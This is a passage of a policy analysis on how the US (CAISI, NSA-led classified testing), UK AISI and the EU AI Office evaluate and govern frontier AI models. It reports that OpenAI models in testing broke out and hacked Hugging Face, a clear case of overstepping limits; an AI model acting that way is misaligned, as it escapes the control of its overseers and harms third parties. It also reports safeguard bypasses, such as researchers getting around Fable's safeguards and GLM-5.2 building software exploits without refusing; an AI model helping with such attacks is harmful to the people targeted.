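An informal reporting line is worse for independence than a formal one. Formally, CAISI's acting director answers to Lutnick. If staff also answer to Cairncross, he could ask them to soften a conclusion without leaving a record that a congressional committee would know to request. The British government at least announced AISI's move publicly.

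### Whether publication really stopped

CAISI published two model assessments in July, after the reported instruction, and guidance in October. The Associated Press's statement in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

On 17 July CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The full report is CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier.

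The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that were plainly malicious. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and didn't mention a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on NIST's website six days later, on 23 July, and the two bodies updated it on 12 August. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and CAISI tested whether it could carry out the same kind of 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 got through 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten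 attempts.

Kimi K3 was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that let them run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, however, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

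The government has not publicly explained how these two assessments fit with the June instruction. The pause may have been short, but it seems more likely that officials made an exception for Chinese models, because the administration had told CAISI in its 2025 AI Action Plan to evaluate them and publish the results "as appropriate".

In October, CAISI and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do. The practices include monitoring the agents, shutting down unwanted activity, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Later that month, the company Scale released a set of test questions on chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI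 partnership* (2026).

On 24 November CAISI asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guide is about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

All this work is useful, and some of it may stay useful longer than any single test result. But it covers how to test models and handle accidents, not what CAISI has found out about a particular model. In early December 2026, NIST's news list showed no model assessment later than the one of Kimi K3. The Associated Press would have been more accurate to write that CAISI had published no new assessment of a model since July.

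### What the assessments left out

CAISI has not published an assessment devoted to an American model since the June instruction, although it tests such models. Its report on GLM-5.2 shows that it had results for at least three of them. In a test of building attacks on Chrome, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38%, against 21% for GLM-5.2. CAISI ran these tests with some of the American models' safeguards switched off, so the scores show what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment, published six days after the GLM-5.2 report, referred to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them.

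The June instruction is only part of the explanation, because the public was already learning little from CAISI about models made by American companies. CAISI's best-known reports under its 2025 name were also about Chinese models: DeepSeek's in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. The joint pre-deployment test with the British dates from when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. The instruction interrupted a series of reports about foreign competitors.

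Neither July assessment covered Chinese censorship or propaganda, although the AI Action Plan had specifically called for CAISI to study them. The omission is understandable for Kimi K3, because the testers wrote that the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to a selection of hacking tests. Hosting does not explain the omission for GLM-5.2, which CAISI had downloaded and was running on its own cloud servers. The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on political content.

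These omissions matter because a government can mislead the public with accurate findings by releasing only the ones it likes. Both July assessments found that the Chinese model trailed the best American ones, a welcome conclusion for any US administration. There is no reason to think CAISI slanted its tests, and outsiders can check some of the results because the Chrome test is public. But CAISI's website has much more information about how GLM-5.2 might help a criminal than about the American models that many more of its readers use.

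### The administration's case

The best argument for moving CAISI closer to the White House is that, working from the Commerce Department, it tested the model at the centre of the summer's biggest AI dispute and its findings had little influence. If the president's advisers are going to make the decisions in such disputes anyway, it is better that they hear from the people who ran the tests. The White House official who complained to The Information about coordination was describing a real problem.

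Security concerns also lend the move some support, because models became much better at hacking in 2026 and some test results belong in classified channels. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Extra money would help, since the office's budget is $10 million.

None of these arguments requires CAISI to stop publishing, though. AISI moved into the prime minister's office in July and published an embarrassing report about its own failed test the following month. The critics in the Associated Press story fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. An order to stop publishing would mute the findings, but the reporting on the June instruction attributes it to security worries and does not mention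 pressure from companies.

OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the instruction became public. Companies rarely lobby for a bigger budget for their own examiner. OpenAI may want a competent federal tester, and it may also prefer an examiner with no power over it to a regulator that would have some.

### A Republican and a Democrat object

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the National Security Agency's role in testing and accepted that advanced models create serious security risks, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

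Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August as the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he complained that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda. He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of the directors, the deleted web page and the blocked reports, and to answer by 1 September.

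Khanna overstated one point when he wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The reporting supports this for Burns, but the Commerce Department said that Fall had resigned, and Khanna said so earlier in the same letter. His complaint about censorship is better founded because the GLM-5.2 report leaves the subject out, although the words "as appropriate" in the AI Action Plan give the administration some discretion.

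Members of both parties want CAISI to publish, which is encouraging, but both letters rest mainly on competition with China. Budd praised CAISI for exposing the faults of Chinese models, and most of Khanna's questions were about Chinese models too. An administration could do much of what they asked by publishing more reports like the one on GLM-5.2 while keeping CAISI's findings about American models inside the government.

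## The June 2026 executive order and testing by security agencies

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, put three agencies in charge of testing how well frontier models can hack. The agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. These agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Ten days after the signing, before the new tests existed, the administration forced Anthropic to shut off its two most powerful models.

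### The text of the order

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the three agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of models' hacking ability. The process had to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The NSA's director makes the final determination and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant and the head of CISA. The order does not make clear whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or does both. It gives the Commerce Department a consultative role in designing the process but does not require the NSA's director to consult the department on the determination. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it notable that the role went to an intelligence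 agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". In his June letter, Senator Budd took this to mean that the NSA director decides what is appropriate (Senator Budd's office). That reading is plausible, but the text makes the agencies jointly responsible for sharing and does not specify who would settle a disagreement. It also does not mention sharing assessments with the public or Congress.

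Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the first partner gets the model, which may be well before the public does.

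Trump was due to sign a version of the order with a longer, 90-day review period on 21 May, but cancelled hours beforehand after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, according to R&D World. They argued that 90 days would slow American companies in their race with China. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build frontier models, so they helped to decide how long reviews of their own companies' models could last.

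Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. But that limit applies only to Section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves the powers other laws give government departments. The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the order left unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as building the tests.

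### The dispute over who should lead

In May, the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large AI evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Commerce Department officials objected, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Both sides had a reasonable case. Lawfare pointed out at the time that the intelligence agencies knew a great deal about cybersecurity, while the Commerce Department's CAISI already had a head start in testing models.

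The order gave neither side what it wanted. Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not get the centre he sought, although his office of only a few dozen staff reportedly led much of the drafting (Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*). The Commerce Department lost more. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes the order as sharing the testing among several national security organisations instead of giving the department's CAISI the central role.

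A second quarrel soon followed between Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency. The dispute with Anthropic had made things worse between them.

### The action against Mythos and Fable

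Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its more powerful Mythos 5, in the week after Trump signed the order. Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that on Friday 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

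The directive barred every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad without a licence, but they can also apply when a foreigner gets access to it inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

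The administration said it was not creating a mandatory licence for new models, then ten days later required a licence for two models already on the market. This was legally consistent because the disclaimer did not affect export law. But a company deciding whether to join a "voluntary" review now knew that officials could restrict its models by other means.

#### Who took part

The Commerce Department issued the directive, but most of what the public knows about who was behind it comes from unnamed sources. Transformer adds Sacks and several business leaders to those who competed to influence Trump's decision, and suggests that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had less influence than the others. It also cites a Politico list of officials in the early discussions, which includes Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, several White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible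 for export controls. The list does not include Chris Fall, then the head of CAISI, who held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

Cyber Security News (2026) reported that both NSA reviewers and Amazon's executives had raised concerns. If so, a security agency's judgement contributed to the decision. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the directive came too early for the order's classified tests to have influenced it.

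#### What the testers knew

Nobody has published what CAISI found in the tests it apparently ran just before the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. It adds that none of them had found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

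According to the same statement, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that this had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told Sy that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted. Officials may have known something worse that they could not reveal, but on the public evidence their response was out of proportion to the fault.

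A warning from another company's chief executive led to a shutdown within hours, and apparently had more influence than CAISI's tests. Transformer also described CAISI as peripheral to the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

#### How access returned

By 27 June Lutnick had allowed Anthropic to restore some access to Mythos 5. In a letter that Bloomberg saw, he said the company's work with the government on the models' risks had produced "significant progress" (Fortune (2026)). On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and the company reopened Fable to users worldwide. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)), but such alignment is not a technical standard that another developer could try to meet.

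Transformer reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. People close to the president therefore appear to have shaped both the shutdown and its end. In its statement, Anthropic did not object to the government being able to block unsafe models, but argued that this power should come from a statute and follow a fair, open process based on technical facts.

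### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal its contents (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day officials explained it to invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that, according to three unnamed sources, the White House did not plan to publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, as The Next Web reported, so the government could publish it.

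The companies knew only slightly more than the public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and the industry had sent back edits. But sources told Axios that officials did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the final version, and that by September some were relying on memory. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Others worried that firms not at the meeting would stay out of the scheme because they knew too little about it (Semafor, *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

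Public knowledge of the contents also comes from unnamed people, who told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several offices review each model, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to those the companies planned to release. The framework has no process for companies to publicly report accidents caused by unreleased models.

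Despite its name, the scheme may not feel voluntary to developers. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before release.

### Security agencies as testers

Security agencies have advantages as testers because they already have buildings and computers designed to keep out foreign spies, who would want to steal an unreleased model. Axios reports that, under the framework, the government keeps models in high-security environments and logs everyone who uses them. AISI's hacking-test accident that summer shows why containment also matters.

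The NSA also has information that a civilian laboratory doesn't. If a model finds an exploitable flaw in widely used software, NSA staff may be able to tell whether a foreign government is already using it. Budd called the agency's cybersecurity expertise "world-class". The agency's standing in government should also help, since a president's advisers would find it harder to ignore the NSA director than a small office at NIST.

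The other two agencies look less prepared. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute and a strong critic of the administration, wrote in June that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It also argued that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. Prestige does not protect a security agency from political direction. The Brennan Center described a "politically motivated purge" of the NSA's leadership in 2025, so the official who decides which models are covered has reason to avoid displeasing the president.

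The most serious objection is that secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether the NSA's tests measure what they should or whether the agency treats every company alike. Some secrecy is necessary, because developers could train their models on published test questions. But the government could publish how many models it has reviewed and how many it has classed as covered without helping attackers.

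The tests are also narrow. The order is about hacking, while CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons and AISI also studies whether people can control AI systems. A model that was poor at hacking but good at explaining how to grow a dangerous virus could fall below the threshold. The framework also refers more broadly to national security risks, which may cover such a model, but it does not define them clearly enough to tell.

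The agencies also use the models they assess. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA's parent department, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), had announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House. If an NSA tester finds that a model is very good at breaking into computers, that ability is both a danger to the public and something the tester's colleagues would like to use.

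That conflict is more likely to affect what the agency does with the test results than how accurate they are, because a customer wants to know what a product can do. The agency might prefer to keep a powerful ability secret, or be lenient with a company it relies on. A dispute between customer and supplier can also cast doubt on an unrelated decision. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was already under way when the Commerce Department acted against Fable. The administration's allies denied any connection, but without published evidence they had no good way to prove there was none.

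Security agencies are therefore well suited to running some of the tests, but they should not be the only ones who know the results. Budd's suggestion that the NSA and CAISI work together, with CAISI publishing what it safely can, would keep most of the advantages.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office would have housed the evaluation centre that Cairncross wanted.

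The other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump gave the group the job of keeping America ahead in AI while protecting the public, but did not specify its powers or who would oversee it (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)). It is a coordinating committee whose job includes promoting AI, and the announcement did not make it a testing body.

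Its first concrete result came on 3 December, when the White House published deadlines for the September accord. Each of the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor, set up an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board members conduct a review by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that all of this remains voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because each company hires its own auditor, the auditors depend for work on the companies they review, which also creates a risk of capture.

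As of 6 December 2026, there was no sign that the agencies had published any test result, threshold or list of covered models under the June order. They can choose to speak publicly, as they did in early December, when the NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking and cybersecurity after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, linked the statement to government calls for a rapid move to stronger encryption. The statement was a warning to upgrade and did not report how any model had performed in the government's tests.

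## The EU AI Office inside the European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, legal powers over the developers of general-purpose AI models. Neither AISI nor CAISI has such powers. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, carries out this work.

The Commission created the Office before the AI Act had passed. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places it in DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, and requires it to follow that department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. The decision gave the Office no autonomy. Shortly before its adoption, Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* reported that officials were still discussing how much autonomy the Office should have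 and whether it would have political objectives of its own.

The AI Act kept this arrangement. Article 3 defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. Under Article 64, the Commission builds up its expertise in AI through the Office. Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so the Office cannot fine a company in its own name. The Commission must entrust enforcement to the Office, but it remains free to organise its own departments.

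### From a test result to a fine

Suppose the Office's testers find that a new American model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, and the developer refuses to fix it. No such case has yet run its course. On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Under the rules, though, a case would go roughly as follows:

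1. A team of technical specialists and lawyers in the Office gathers the evidence and drafts a decision.
2. The head of the Office sends the draft to the director-general of DG CONNECT, the official who runs the department.
3. DG CONNECT consults the Commission's lawyers and other interested departments. With an American developer, those could include the trade department, which would have to handle any retaliation.
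4. The developer sees the case against it and replies.
5. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, takes the draft to the college, the 27 commissioners who make the Commission's decisions together. If they vote, a majority of all the members must agree.
6. A commissioner signs on behalf of the whole Commission, as Thierry Breton did for the decision that created the Office.

The college can let one commissioner or a senior official handle routine matters, such as a request for documents, but a large fine would almost certainly go to the full college.

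National governments propose the commissioners and the European Parliament approves them, so politicians make the final decision. They might have good reasons not to impose a fine, such as fear of a trade war that would do far more harm than the fine would do good. But the testers' finding reaches them as part of the draft decision. If the commissioners drop the case, the 2024 decision that established the Office gives it no right to publish the finding.

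### Leadership, money and staff

The Commission appoints the Office's director, and the AI Act sets no fixed term for the post. In March 2026 the director was Lucilla Sioli, according to the Wikipedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. EU officials have good job security, so a director is very unlikely to be gone after four days, as Collin Burns was at CAISI. But the EU's staff rules let the Commission move officials to other posts, or retire a director early, "in the interests of the service".

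The Office runs on public money and takes no fees from developers. Digital Watch reported that the draft decision gave it a separate budget line, but the final version does not. DG CONNECT had to find the Office's officials among its existing staff, and the Office's operating costs come from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, according to the European Parliament's summary.

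The Office had 145 staff in late July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Other counts of the safety team that year range from 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) to just over 40 (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). AISI's technical team was more than twice the size of the Office's safety team.

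The AI Office may get more staff. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), reported at the end of July that the Office was already expanding by 38 people. Soares described the 38 posts as a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), suggests that Soares was right. It advertises about 40 enforcement jobs during 2027, which the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel. The first contract lasts one year and the Commission can extend it up to a total of six, so a tester whose contract is about to expire isn't in a strong position to insist on a conclusion that the department dislikes.

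The Office also struggles to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that AISI could pay more than normal civil service salaries, while the Office took several months to recruit people, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. The Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, which rules out many people who have worked at the leading American and British laboratories.

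The Office has better access than AISI or CAISI because the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models since 2 August 2026. Developers that disobey the Commission's binding decisions risk a fine. However, the commissioners have no duty to respond to what the Office's testers tell them.

The Office's work is also harder to end. The Commission could split, merge or rename the Office by changing its own 2024 decision, much as Burnham moved AISI. But it could not stop supervising frontier models, because the Act gives it that job, and only Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can change the Act.

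### Promoting AI and policing it

The Office has to promote AI as well as supervise it. The 2024 decision gives it the task of speeding up the development and use of "trustworthy" AI and supporting the EU's competitiveness. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, four of which work on areas such as robotics, innovation and health. According to staff figures that Soares obtained, 72 of the Office's 145 people work in the two units that regulate and test. Staff who test AI and staff who promote it also share a director, which is a closer tie than the shared adviser in Britain.

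The conflict of interest probably depends on where a company comes from. An office that wants to build up European AI has little reason to protect OpenAI but some reason to be lenient with Mistral, the French developer. Even if the Office treats every company alike, American critics can cite its promotional work to argue otherwise.

### The independence rule for national authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Each EU country must choose these authorities to enforce other parts of the Act, such as the rules on AI used in hiring or in medical devices. No equivalent rule separates the Office from the commissioners, so a national inspector has a firmer legal basis for resisting a minister than a tester at the Office has for resisting a commissioner.

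The EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from any government or other body, and the Commission would cite this rule to defend its independence. The rule protects the Office from pressure by national governments such as France or Germany, but it does not protect the Office's testers from the commissioners themselves, who have to consider trade, industry and the next budget as well as whether a model is dangerous.

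The gap also widened slightly in July 2026, when the EU extended the Office's exclusive control to AI systems that one company builds on a model from another company in the same group. That control now also covers AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Exceptions include law enforcement, border management and the courts. Putting the largest systems under one well-informed supervisor makes sense, but it takes them away from authorities that Article 70 covers.

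### The scientific panel

The Act's main internal check is a panel of independent scientists. Article 68 forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone, a protection the Office's own staff lack. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

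The Commission appointed all 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. At least 80% must come from the EU and a few closely linked countries such as Norway, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the panel can include some of the foreign experts whom the Office cannot hire.

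Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model is capable enough to belong in the Act's top category, models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts.

An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but the Commission "may" then use its powers after informing a board of representatives from the member states. It can also open an investigation without an alert. An alert adds a written warning from scientists the Commission chose, which a commissioner would find awkward to explain away if the model later caused harm.

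The scientific panel has probably not issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the meeting on 23 November, does not mention one and describes members still working out the scope of their first projects. The panel had held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. It then contributed questions to the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether their incidents had affected the EU.

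The panel has made a respectable start for a group less than six months old. It is too early to tell how it would behave in a dispute with the Commission, which decides whether to renew panel members' terms. The Office also serves as the panel's secretariat, organising its meetings and preparing its documents, so the panel would depend on the Office for administrative help even if it wanted to complain that the Office was ignoring a danger.

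### Courts and Parliament

A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase any fine it imposes. This discourages the Commission from punishing a company on weak evidence, since the Commission's lawyers would have to defend that evidence before independent judges.

The courts are much less useful against a decision to do nothing. If the college shelved a well-founded case, the developer would have no reason to sue, and outsiders might not know the case existed.

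A question from a member of the European Parliament produced the staff figures that Agence Europe reported, and a working group of members follows how the Commission applies the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). It is a good sign for accountability that he criticized a Commission led by someone from his own political family.

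Parliament's strongest power over the Commission is to remove all of it with a two-thirds vote. It cannot dismiss a single commissioner, and it is unlikely to remove the EU's whole executive over one suppressed test result.

### Pressure from Washington

Pressure on the Commission is easy to document. Its effects on frontier AI enforcement are not.

In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law separate from the AI Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. Most of the leading frontier developers are also American, so the commissioners can expect the same reaction if they fine one of them under the AI Act.

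The Commission announced the Google fine even though it could have foreseen Trump's anger, then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Both steps suggest that it has not given in to pressure.

There is better evidence that fear of the consequences has affected new rules. In September the New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly. According to Uuk's summary, they were weighing the economic and geopolitical harm that stricter rules could do if other countries did not follow.

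Just before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups sent a letter urging von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

Enforcement started slowly, but Trump is not the only possible explanation. The Commission had few staff, and its powers were new. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's models were in testing when they broke out and hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July. The Commission may have hesitated because it was unsure whether the Act covered the incident.

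### Pressure from industry

Companies influence the Office through its code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document they can use to show they are following the Act. The Office draws up such codes with leading developers, scientists and other experts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

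Companies can exert pressure by refusing to sign a voluntary code, because the code loses much of its value if important companies reject it. But Meta still has to obey the Act despite refusing, and readers cannot tell from the list of signatories whether lobbying softened the text before anyone signed it.

The Office's dependence on the companies' knowledge is a more lasting problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still partly define what counts as "frontier", safe and compliant, using their own criteria. They also decide when they have tested enough, and do not have to disclose that as a decision. An office that judges companies by standards they helped to write could come to see safety as they do, even if no company asks for favourable treatment. The remedy is enough skilled staff to question the companies' methods, so solving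 this problem also depends on hiring.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The largest change to the Act so far is the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, according to euaiact.com's guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It repealed nothing already in force and added two prohibitions, one of which covers AI that creates intimate images of people without their consent.

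The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives three official reasons for the changes: technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The New York Times also blamed fears about European competitiveness for slowing the Act down. Both explanations are plausible. Companies can hardly follow unfinished standards, and a government less worried about growth might have pushed harder to finish them.

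The omnibus gave the AI Office a wider remit and new investigative powers, and enforcement for frontier models started on 2 August 2026. The amendments are good evidence that the EU will relax AI rules when they look expensive, but they don't show that anyone has weakened the supervision of the most powerful models.

### The case for a separate agency

In its 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The negotiators scaled this down to a part of the Commission, according to *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post based on reporting by the news site Euractiv.

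In the 2024 decision, the Commission argued for building expertise at EU level and laying the foundations of a "single governance system". The argument from scale is convincing, because a handful of companies sell the same models in all 27 countries and it would be wasteful for each country to build its own testing laboratory. A Commission decision also carries legal weight across the EU, and the commissioners who make it answer to an elected Parliament.

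An EU agency could provide the same scale as the Commission, so the better reason to keep decisions in the Commission is their legal weight. Since a 1958 judgment called *Meroni*, the EU courts have limited how much discretion lawmakers can give to agencies. An agency that could weigh public safety against trade and then fine a company billions of euros might not survive a legal challenge.

That would be much less of an obstacle to an agency that only established the facts. The EU already does something similar with medicines: scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a new drug, the Commission decides whether to authorise it, and the agency publishes its assessment. If AI models were reviewed the same way, the commissioners could still decide that a fine was not worth a trade war, but the testers' findings would already be public.

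A new agency would need new legislation and would compete for specialists the Office already has trouble hiring. It would be easier to extend Article 70's duty of independence to the Office's testers and let them publish their findings, with dangerous details removed, whatever the commissioners decide.

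## Voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models

AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements for access to frontier models and cannot penalise a developer that refuses, whereas the European Commission can demand access. Private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, also need developers' consent. They have published much more about their terms than the two governments have, so their agreements give some idea of what a company will accept.

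### From a signature to a result

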